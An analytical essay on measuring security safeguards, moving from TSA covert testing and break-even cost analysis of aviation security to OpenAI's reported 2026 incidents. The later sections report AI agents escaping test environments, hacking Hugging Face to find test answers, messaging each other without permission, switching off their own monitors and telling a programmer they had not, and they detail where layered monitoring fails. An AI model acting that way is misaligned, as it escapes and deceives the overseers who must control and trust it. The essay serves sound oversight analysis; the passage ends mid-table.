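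The law required the department to say by 30 January 2026 what it would do. Noem testified that it had carried out all the recommendations, but in March Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, according to CBS News. The department had also limited access to the key finding to 13 people, none of them at the TSA. Asked about the tests, it said the TSA had run more than 1,000 of its own within a year, which does not show how well screening worked. In April Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that the TSA bring the rule back.

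The testers' finding is the best public evidence about the shoe rule, but it covers only what happens when shoes stay on. Scanners that cannot check shoes will miss a bomb hidden in one. How much the rule had helped depends on how often screeners would have recognised the same bomb on an X-ray screen. If they caught 20% of such bombs, ending the rule raised the miss rate from 80% to 100% in lanes with those scanners. If they caught 5%, the miss rate rose only from 95% to 100%. The true detection rate could be much higher than either figure, because shoes are simpler than packed bags.

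A small experiment could have shown whether taking shoes off helped screeners find bombs. Testers with identical mock bombs in their shoes would go through ordinary lanes, half with their shoes off and half with them on. If the detection rates were 20% with shoes off and 5% with shoes on, about 75 tests of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The department could have run these 150 tests before it ended the rule in July 2025, or ended the rule first at randomly chosen airports and sent testers both there and to airports that kept it. It could also have run the tests in 2006, before it asked hundreds of millions of passengers a year to take off their shoes.

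### What covert tests leave out

The Department of Homeland Security calculates risk from how likely an attack is, how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, and how much harm it would do. A covert test measures part of the chance of success. It cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, or how many gave up because they expected screeners to catch them.

Getting a bomb past the checkpoint is also only one step in an attack, as the failures of Reid and Abdulmutallab showed. A tester's device does not have to work, so the tester avoids the hardest part of a real bomb-maker's job, which is hiding the device without making it unreliable. Screening may therefore have prevented deaths by forcing attackers to use small, awkward bombs, and the miss rate would not measure that effect.

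Testers also know the procedures and the equipment, and experts who have read the latest intelligence build their devices. They are probably calmer than attackers, because they do not risk prison if they are caught. Screeners therefore miss testers more often than they would miss most attackers, who may be working from rumours and instructions on the internet.

Other differences between testers and attackers favor the attackers. A patient group can send people through a checkpoint with harmless objects to learn what screeners notice, then try again at another airport. It can also avoid the checkpoint by recruiting an airport worker. The inspector general reported weaknesses in 2019 after testers tried to enter secure areas at nine airports. Tests of passenger screening don't measure the risk of someone bypassing the checkpoint, even if the TSA passes every one.

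The choice of tests also affects the miss rate. The Inspection office told GAO that it generally did not spend its limited resources on weaknesses it already understood. That is a sensible way to find new problems, but the resulting miss rates are not an average over all the attacks someone might attempt.

### Why so few attacks get through a weak checkpoint

Screeners could miss about 95% of test weapons while attacks on flights from American airports stayed rare only if attackers rarely came to the checkpoints. No attacker brought down an airliner that had left an American airport between 2002 and 2024. By the rule of three, 23 years without such an attack rule out an average of more than about one every eight years. If 95% of attackers got past the screeners and all their bombs worked, attackers could have come to the checkpoints no more than about once every seven years. If only one bomb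 in four worked, the limit rises to about one attacker every two years.

Attackers who got past screening and then failed would also be known about. Reid made the news when he tried to set fire to his shoes in front of about 200 people, and both he and Abdulmutallab had boarded in Europe. At a miss rate of 95%, 19 of every 20 attackers would get on board, so even a modest number of attempts from American airports would have led to far more failed bombings and struggles in the cabin than the known cases. This is a reason to doubt that cockpit doors, air marshals and alert passengers alone explain the scarcity of successful attacks, because they act only after an attacker has boarded. They could still limit the damage that a rare attacker does.

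Something must therefore keep attackers from arriving at checkpoints. One possibility is that very few people in the United States both want to destroy an airliner and can build a working bomb. Bombings are also rare in places people can enter without screening, such as railway stations and the queue in front of the checkpoint, which supports this explanation. If screening were the main obstacle, one would expect attackers to turn to those places more often.

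Another possibility is that attackers believe the checkpoints work. Deterrence depends on what they think their chances are, and they do not see classified test results. The 2015 leak accidentally tested this idea by making public that testers had got through 67 times in 70. No wave of attempts followed, which is mild evidence that false confidence in the screeners was not deterring many attackers. However, the TSA announced its retraining at almost the same time, and a few extra plots could have gone unnoticed.

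Even a checkpoint that attackers know is weak might deter them. A group that needs five armed people on one flight has a 77% chance of getting them all through if screeners miss each weapon 95% of the time, and a 33% chance if they miss each one 80% of the time. These figures assume that the five results are independent, but one arrest could well alert the police to the other four. Weak screening is therefore a better defence against a team like those of 11 September than against a lone bomber, who would probably get through.

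The remaining explanation is that investigators stop plots before anyone reaches an airport, as British police did with the liquid-bomb plot of 2006. Bumgardner told the committee that the TSA relies on 20 layers of security, and watch lists and police work can reduce the number of attackers who arrive. Covert tests cannot show whether few attackers arrive because of these measures or because few people plan attacks, since testers start at the airport with clean records and nobody looking for them.

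Few attempts on board are known, so the most likely explanation is that few attackers come to checkpoints, whatever the reason. Their small number also limits what better screening could achieve against terrorism. If one attacker came to a checkpoint every ten years, cutting the miss rate from 95% to 80% would stop one attacker every 67 years on average. If one came every two years, it would stop one every 13 years.

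## Calculating how much harm a measure would have to prevent

Covert tests can show how often screeners miss a weapon, but not whether better screening is worth its cost. An improvement that cost $1 billion a year and stopped one attacker every 67 years would cost $67 billion per attacker stopped. It would be worth the money only if each attacker would otherwise do more than $67 billion of damage.

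This kind of reasoning is called break-even analysis. The analyst gives up on showing whether a measure worked and asks how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. A measure's yearly benefit is the number of attacks expected each year without it, multiplied by the loss from each attack and by the share of that loss the measure prevents, which analysts call the risk reduction. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even rate:

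attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × loss per attack)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk of an attack by 10%, and an attack would cost $50 billion. The measure breaks even if the chance of an attack each year without it is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 50) = 0.2, or 20%. An official deciding whether to pay for it only needs to know whether attacks would happen more or less than once every five years on average.

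The answer moves in step with each input, so a tenfold error in one of them produces a tenfold error in the result.

| Change to one input | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| None | One attack in 5 years |
| The measure costs $100 million a year | One in 50 years |
| The attack would cost $500 billion | One in 50 years |
| The attack would cost $5 billion | Two a year |
| The measure reduces the risk by 1% | Two a year |

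Officials usually know a measure's cost fairly well, so most of the doubt lies in the loss from an attack and how much the measure reduces the risk. Errors in these two estimates multiply. If the true values are each a third of what was estimated, the break-even rate rises ninefold, from one attack in five years to nearly two a year.

### American spending on homeland security

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, have applied the method most widely. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they estimated that American governments spent $75 billion a year more on domestic security and intelligence in 2009 than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public would stop half of all attacks, and that the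 extra spending stopped another 45%. They considered both assumptions favourable to the extra spending.

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A bombing like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 (a high estimate) | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 (a high estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of 11 September | About 1 a year |
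| $1 trillion | A nuclear explosion in a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart write that the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks of the Times Square kind each year, but by their own figures it would have to stop only 750. With a 45% risk reduction, it would stop 750 of 1,667 attacks, and 750 attacks at $100 million each come to $75 billion, the amount spent. Either number is far beyond anything the United States has experienced. A better estimate of effectiveness could not change the conclusion, because even if the spending stopped every attack, there would have to be 750 a year for it to break even.

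The same calculation can use deaths instead of dollars. *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank with which Mueller is affiliated, values a life at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the $72 billion that the government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. The institute notes that Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001. But those deaths happened with the spending in place, so they don't show how many more people would have died without it. A better comparison is the worldwide average of about 420 deaths a year from international terrorism between 1968 and 2006, which Mueller and Stewart cite in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). Most of those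 years came before the extra spending, and the worldwide average was still less than a tenth of the deaths that the spending would have to prevent each year in the United States alone.

### Air marshals and cockpit doors

A total of $75 billion covers many measures, some of which may be good value. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared two measures that airlines and the government adopted to prevent another hijacking like those of 11 September. They estimated that air marshals cost $180 million for each life saved, and that hardened cockpit doors cost $800,000. American regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life.

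Stewart and Mueller used the same assumptions to estimate how many lives air marshals and cockpit doors save. They supposed that without new security, terrorists would repeat the attacks of 11 September every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. Intelligence, screening and other precautions before boarding would halve that risk. They divided the other half equally between cockpit doors, passengers and crew who fight back, and air marshals, so each accounted for 16.67% of the total. Marshals can act only on flights they are aboard, which Stewart and Mueller put at 10%, so the marshals' share fell to 1.67%, or five lives a year. The marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the first-class seats that airlines give them. The doors cost $40 million a year and, by the same reasoning, save 50 lives a year.

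Marshals therefore cost 225 times as much per life saved, because they cost 22.5 times as much a year and prevent a tenth as much harm. The guess about how often terrorists would attack does not affect this ratio, but it does affect whether either measure is worth buying. If the attack came once a century instead of once a decade, doors would cost $8 million per life, still within the accepted range. If it came every year, marshals would still cost $18 million per life. Stewart and Mueller also found that doors would remain acceptable even if they were only a tenth as effective as assumed.

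Counting only lives makes both measures look worse than they are. Stewart and Mueller later estimated that the 11 September attacks cost up to $200 billion in total, including damage and lost business. If such an attack came every ten years, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year, and the marshals' 1.67% reduction in risk would be worth about $330 million a year. The marshals would still fail the test, but they would cost less than three times their benefit, instead of 18 times when only lives count and each is valued at $10 million.

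Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used the wider measure of loss. They assumed that a hijacked airliner flown into a major building would cost $50 billion, and that other security measures would foil 93% of hijacking plots. Air marshals, by then costing $1.2 billion a year, would raise the share of plots foiled by about one percentage point, so they would break even if there were 2.4 plots a year. On the same assumptions, a light barrier that the crew closes in front of the cockpit whenever the door has to open in flight would add about five points for $13.5 million a year, and would break even at one plot in 200 years.

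Stewart and Mueller's arithmetic works only if the 2.4 attacks include plots that other measures would foil, although they describe these as attacks that would otherwise succeed. An official might prefer to count only the hijackings that no other measure would stop. Marshals on 10% of flights would stop a tenth of those, so the break-even rate would be 1.2 ÷ (0.1 × 50), or 24% a year, about one hijacking every four years.

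Even this lower rate does not fit the record. With marshals on 10% of flights, nine in ten of these hijackers would have succeeded, so hijackers should have crashed about five airliners between 2002 and 2024. They crashed none, and the chance of that at this rate is less than 1%.

That argument assumes that marshals stop only the hijackers they meet. But a group planning a hijacking cannot know which flights have marshals, and the chance of meeting one might deter it. If marshals deterred every hijacking that would otherwise succeed, they would break even if the chance of such a hijacking were 2.4% a year, or one in about 42 years, and the quiet record would be no evidence against them. The case for air marshals therefore depends almost entirely on deterrence. Stewart and Mueller doubt that the deterrent effect is large when marshals cover so few flights, but they have no measurement of it.

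### What the government had calculated

In 2017 GAO reported that the TSA also had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its aviation security measures, although officials called deterrence one of the air marshals' main contributions. The marshals cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. A tool available since 2014 let the TSA compare the effectiveness of some combinations of measures, but the agency had never systematically compared the cost and effectiveness of all its measures. Officials said this was difficult because the system was always changing.

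GAO recommended that the TSA do both, and has since recorded both recommendations as implemented. From 2018 to 2021, the TSA studied how attackers might change their plans in response to screening and air marshals, and the department studied whether it could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers. The TSA also began to weigh cost and effectiveness when choosing how to fill security gaps. GAO's account of this work includes no estimate of how many attacks any measure deters, so the figure needed in the air marshals' case is still missing from the public record.

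Seven years earlier, the department had received a broader warning in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress had requested from a committee of outside experts. The committee found the department's general framework appropriate and its analysis of natural disasters mature, according to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010). But it had "only low confidence" in most of the department's other risk analyses, in a passage that Mueller and Stewart quote. The difference makes sense, since there are long records of floods and hurricanes, and they do not adapt to defences.

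Some of the department's errors had nothing to do with the difficulty of predicting terrorists. To decide which targets to protect, it often scored vulnerability and consequences out of 80 and the likelihood of attack out of 20, then added the two. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying the scores would have given it zero. In 2010 the department began installing full-body scanners that would cost $1.2 billion a year. GAO had called a cost-benefit analysis important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had done one. They calculated that one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90% certain the scanners were worth the money.

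Politicians have little reason to ask for such figures. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that the incentives "work only one way". If no attack follows, supporters of more spending can say it worked, and if one does, they can say the country needs more. A politician who wants to spend less can never be proved right, and will get the blame for the next attack.

### Objections to the method

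Break-even analysis removes the need to estimate how often attacks would happen, but someone still has to judge whether the break-even rate is plausible. Mueller and Stewart look to insurance premiums for a market estimate of the risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. However, the US government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, so premiums may understate the risk.

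The other inputs are partly guesses too. Stewart and Mueller (2018) had so little data for *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* that they rated each layer of security in words and then converted the words into numbers. "Probably not" became 25%, for example. They concluded that the layers together stop 93.1% of bombing attempts by a terrorist organisation, and called this robust because changing the inputs usually moved it by no more than four percentage points. If checkpoint screeners stopped only 5% of attackers, close to the rate in the 2015 covert tests, the total would fall only to 90.6%, but the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 6.9% to 9.4%, an increase of over a third.

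Attackers can also respond to a measure by changing targets or methods. The risk analysts Cox and Brown have argued that formulas of this kind work better for machines and weather than for intelligent opponents. If half the harm a measure seems to prevent moves to another target, the true risk reduction is half the estimate and the break-even rate doubles. Stewart and Mueller answer that most terrorists are less skilled and adaptable than people fear. They also tested a case in which terrorists trick an innocent traveller into carrying the bomb, which would bypass intelligence, police and watch lists. The share of attempts stopped fell to 88.6%, then recovered to 91.2% when they allowed for the greater difficulty of building a bomb that goes off without its owner. The test is useful, but it covers only changes of method that the researchers thought of.

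The result can depend on how often very large losses are assumed to happen. Suppose that, without the extra $75 billion a year, the United States would suffer an attack like the London bombings every year, another 11 September every ten years, and a nuclear explosion in New York every 300 years. Using Mueller and Stewart's losses and their 45% risk reduction, the spending would be worth about $19 billion a year, a quarter of its cost. If the nuclear explosion came every 30 years instead, the spending would be worth about $86 billion a year, more than its cost. We can't tell from the record which rate is right. Terrorists have never exploded a nuclear weapon, but by the rule of three, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only rates above about one in 27 years. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one instead of on guarding buildings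 against small bombs. That is a good argument against much of the spending, though some of it, such as intelligence work, could help against both.

Fear and lost trust are the hardest harms to put a dollar value on. In Stewart and Mueller's upper estimate of $200 billion for the 11 September attacks, deaths account for about $20 billion, physical damage for $30 billion, and the effect on the economy for the remaining $150 billion. Much of that economic effect came from how people reacted, and they might react more weakly or more strongly to a second attack. People may also reasonably want to pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. In Stewart and Mueller's tests, a very risk-averse official had a 48% chance of preferring to keep the air marshals even if the yearly chance of attack was only 1%. Security measures can also cause harm that is not counted in their budgets. By one estimate, airport delays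 and added costs led more travellers to drive instead of fly, causing about 500 more road deaths a year, compared with the 300 deaths a year that Stewart and Mueller assumed from repeated hijackings.

Stewart and Mueller's general reply is that their assumptions are open, so critics can challenge any of them and recalculate. This is an advantage over claiming that layers of security make a system resilient, which gives critics nothing to check. Open assumptions help most when one measure does better than another under every plausible assumption. The cockpit barrier breaks even at one plot in 22 years in their least favourable case, while air marshals need a plot about every three years to break even in the most favourable case they tabulate. Only a large deterrent effect, which those cases leave out, could reverse that ranking.

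## What OpenAI's evidence after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach can show

The case for air marshals depends on a deterrent effect that nobody has measured. There is more evidence about the safeguards OpenAI adopted in response to the breach. The company published test results for them about three months after the breach, but it produced most of the evidence itself.

### The breach and the changes that followed

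In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, in closed environments without internet access. Some of the agents got out, and from 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's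 staff to the agents, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

OpenAI already had monitors that looked for misbehaving agents, but they were not running during these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company also left out the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the tests were meant to measure the most the models could do.

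The main changes came in this order:

- 18 August: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stronger isolation for research environments and much wider monitoring of agents. The company had also paused some training for two weeks.
- 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after another agent escaped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).
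- 29 October: OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the new monitoring system and the tests of it.
- 9 November: A post on OpenAI's *Safety* page introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI jobs.
- 18 November: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised the safeguards from training to public release.

The August announcement gave outsiders a standard for judging later events. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For alerts of the highest priority, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

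### The replay test

OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity of the July agents. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

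The test was worth running because a failure would have been alarming. But a pass is the least anyone should expect and shows little about how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had studied the incident before testing them on it. In August OpenAI wrote that it had improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July "using the hindsight of our investigation".

Even if the incident had been new to the monitors, it would have been a single trial. A monitor that catches 5% of incidents would have a 5% chance of catching that one, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only detection rates below 5%.

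The July incident was also easier to notice than most because so many agents took part. Suppose the monitors have a 5% chance of flagging any one misbehaving agent. They would miss a lone agent 95% of the time, but if 100 agents misbehave and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Lone agents do cause incidents. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. OpenAI found the case on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing past activity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Replaying that case would be a harder test.

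Replaying a known incident also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every agent would pass. If a company's agents did a million harmless jobs a week and its monitors raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, staff would get one about every ten minutes, day and night, and would probably stop treating each one as an emergency. The 30-minute result is much stronger evidence if the same monitors, at the same settings, rarely raise false alarms during ordinary work.

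It is also unclear whether the new monitors raised the alarm in the replay because OpenAI had improved them or only because they were switched on. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claimed that the guardrails it uses in its public products "would have detected" the July activity. If that is right, the main fault in July was that the safeguards were not running, and the most useful change was to run them during tests. OpenAI could check which explanation is right by replaying the incident with the monitors it had at the start of July.

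The replay also ends when the alarm goes off, and whether an alarm prevents a breach depends on what people do next. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the security team opened an investigation after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The team closed the gaps it found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI reports that the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand how much they mattered. ITPro reports that the company has since admitted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". A replay cannot show whether staff would now recognise that such warnings are connected.

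A better replay would use incidents that the monitors' developers had never seen. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations that its agents bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, according to Mediafax, so OpenAI should have enough recordings. It could use half of them to improve the monitors and the other half to test them. If the monitors caught all of 40 unseen incidents, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 7.5%, by the rule of three. If they caught 36, the 95% range would be about 3% to 24%. Both estimates would apply only to incidents that somebody had already found, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

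Simulated attacks avoid this problem, and OpenAI's account of 29 October includes them, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Such tests can cover failures that have never happened, but only ones the testers have thought of. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so results from the July recording may not hold for later models.

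### The September escape as a live trial

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to work out from a few clues who wrote a blog post when it used a mistake in the network settings to reach a public chatbot on the internet. This escape was a fairer test of OpenAI's monitors than the replay, because nobody staged it and OpenAI could not have tuned the monitors to it in advance.

The monitors flagged the escape after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax. If the alert had the highest priority, the August standard called for a pause about 45 minutes after the escape unless staff had shown the alert to be false.

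| Part of the safeguard | How it performed in September |
|---|---|
| Keeping the agent in its closed environment | Failed |
| Raising an alarm | Worked, in about 15 minutes |
| Starting a human review | Worked, three minutes after the alarm |
| Stopping the run | Slow, after about two and a half hours |
| Rating similar cases correctly | Failed in some of them |

The last row matters because 15 minutes is the time for a case that the monitors caught. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that other agents had reached outside services in the same way, and that the monitors had underrated some of these cases. In some, the system had taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not got out, even though sending requests to outside services meant that it had. If, for illustration, there were four other escapes and the monitors underrated all of them,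 the system would have raised a proper alarm for one escape in five.

OpenAI has since changed the parts that failed. Mediafax reports that the company added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of escape. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, according to EconoTimes. That would have saved little time in September if the delay came from deciding whether to stop the run. OpenAI reports that its system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which addresses the failure better because it removes that decision. But the pause can start only if the system detects that a model has got out, and it got this wrong in some of the earlier cases.

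Together, the replay and the September escape give a rough idea of the margin for error. If staff had stopped the July agents two and a half hours after they escaped, that would have been about 28 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Even the slow September response would have been fast enough in July, provided that staff took the alarm seriously, but it would have been too slow for an agent that broke into another company's systems within an hour.

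The 11-day halt gave engineers time to find and close the gap. The lack of escapes from training during the halt does not show that the repairs worked, because the most capable models were not in training. That evidence has to come from the period after OpenAI resumed work on 1 October.

### Incident counts

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to EconoTimes, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, cited at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped their testing environments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These figures come from the plaintiff, and even if accurate, they do not show whether the agents' behaviour is getting worse.

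A public count of incidents, like a count of seized guns, depends on how many there were and what share was found. It also depends on what share of those found the company disclosed. Suppose a company's agents cause 40 incidents in the spring, and it finds a quarter of them and discloses half of what it finds. The public learns of five. In the autumn the agents cause only 20, but the company finds 80% and discloses all of those, so the public count rises to 16 even though the number of incidents has halved.

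There is some evidence that all of these quantities changed in 2026. OpenAI's agents behaved worse over at least one period. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the July breach and found that, as the run went on, agents more often probed the limits of their environment and sent one another unauthorised messages.

OpenAI was also searching harder for incidents. It found the Australian case only because it reviewed old activity, and Mediafax reports that the company expects the review to last several months. Each old incident it finds will raise the count, regardless of what the agents are doing now.

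OpenAI is also disclosing a wider range of incidents. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security issue. It now keeps a month-by-month page of cases in which misbehaving models affected outsiders. This category covers more than break-ins, so the list is longer. According to EconoTimes, employees can also flag incidents for possible disclosure, and an internal advisory group considers any disagreements.

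The count would also rise if OpenAI ran more agents, so an analyst would have to divide it by the number of jobs the agents did.

The definition of one incident also varies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry for the July breach is OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). A week later the database added OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), which appears to cover the same episode but lists four other platforms. The July episode is therefore one incident in California's count and apparently two in the OECD's. Counting each platform separately would make it five, and counting each agent that joined the attack would make it about 700.

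A trend is easier to interpret if the detection method stays the same. OpenAI's finding about the training run has this advantage because the company went back and applied its latest monitoring methods to the recordings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking such flags through training to notice emerging or worsening behaviour. The company could extend this method by running one version of its monitors on a random sample of recordings from each month. The monitors would still miss behaviour they cannot recognise, but changes to the monitors would no longer affect the rate of flagged behaviour.

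Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic has disclosed cases in which its agents accessed outside systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, and ITPro reports that Meta made a similar admission. If OpenAI's list is longer, its agents may behave worse, or it may run more agents or have searched more thoroughly.

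Anthropic's changes are hard to judge for a different reason. According to InfoCom, the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks for its new advanced models, but said the decision was independent of any security incidents. OpenAI tied its September halt to a particular escape, so outsiders can ask whether it fixed the cause. Anthropic's delay was not a response to an incident, so it has no equivalent test, and a later fall in the company's incidents would not show that the delay had worked.

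### The random 5% of unflagged activity

Replays and incident counts cover only known incidents. OpenAI also checks a random sample of unflagged activity to estimate how many incidents its monitors miss.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitoring system has several layers. Activation probes, which are detectors that use little compute, first screen the work for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer examines whatever the probes flag, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to people. OpenAI set the probes to flag generously, which produces more false alarms, but it is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag.

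Suppose the probes leave 200,000 records unflagged, and the reviewer checks a random 10,000 of them and finds no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged records probably contain misbehaviour, which still allows up to about 60 such records in the 200,000. If there were 60, each would have a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

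The upper bound on the number of misses falls only if the reviewer checks a larger share of the unflagged records. If the probes left 2 million records unflagged and the reviewer found no misses in 5% of them (100,000), the upper bound on the miss rate would be ten times lower, but there could still be up to about 60 misses.

| Share of unflagged records checked | Most misses still plausible if the check finds none |
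|---|---|
| 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 4 |

A larger share costs more. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount it was monitoring.

If the reviewer found two misses in its 5% sample, the best estimate would be 40 misses in total, with a 95% range from about 5 to about 145. Engineers could conclude that the probes needed work, but the review would have caught only two of the estimated 40. Sampling helps measure the probes but does little to stop a particular incident, because a miss that leaves a single record has only a 5% chance of being reviewed. An incident that leaves 50 unflagged records has a 92% chance of having at least one in the sample, although a single record may look harmless without the others.

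These figures count only the misses that the reviewer can recognise. If it recognises half of the misbehaviour it sees, a clean sample is compatible with up to about 120 misses instead of 60, and if it recognises a tenth, about 600. If the reviewer can't recognise the kinds of misbehaviour that the probes miss, the sample will be clean however many misses there are. Such mistakes are plausible, since OpenAI's system had already misread some of the escapes it found in September. OpenAI could measure how often the reviewer fails by planting recordings of known misbehaviour in the sample, as covert testers carry mock weapons through a checkpoint.

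The sample also leaves out some of the most important activity. Training runs of the most capable models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This is more thorough, because the reviewer examines all of that activity instead of 5% of what the probes let through. But the sample then gives no information about what the reviewer misses there. OpenAI's October account also covers separate audits of current internal traffic, which could fill the gap if the auditors can recognise misbehaviour that the reviewer cannot.

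Some activity may never reach the monitors. On 3 October, two days after the halt ended, an agent that OpenAI had told not to send messages on the company's chat system treated this instruction as permission to switch off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October, along with several others in which agents had started software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the company did not class the two incidents among its most severe and was making its monitors harder to disable. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers had also found a flaw that could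 have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

By 18 November OpenAI reported that it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Checking that claim would require a count of jobs that does not depend on the monitors, such as one taken from records of which jobs ran on the company's computers. If those records listed 100,000 jobs and the monitors had logged 99,900, then 100 jobs would have run unmonitored, and none of them could have appeared in the 5% sample.

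## Testing safeguards on AI models that keep changing

OpenAI has only a few real escapes to judge its monitors by. A developer can get much more evidence from simulation, by putting copies of one model in the same situation thousands of times and switching a safeguard on for half of them. Nobody could do this with hijackers and cockpit doors. The runs without the safeguard hurt nobody and show directly, at least inside the simulation, what would happen without it.

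### Comparing runs with and without a safeguard

Testers start with scenarios in which an agent can finish its job safely but also has an opportunity to do harm. They set some aside at random and keep them from the engineers who train the model and adjust the safeguard. When the engineers have finished, the testers run each held-back scenario many times with the safeguard and equally often without it, keeping the model, instructions and tools the same. Graders who do not know which runs had the safeguard then decide which ones ended in harm. The safeguard's effect in those scenarios is the difference between the rates of harm with and without it.

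OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, includes a comparison of this kind. The safeguard was a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling an agent when it must stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested agents in realistic email, messaging and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely, and counted unwanted outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised transactions.

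| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
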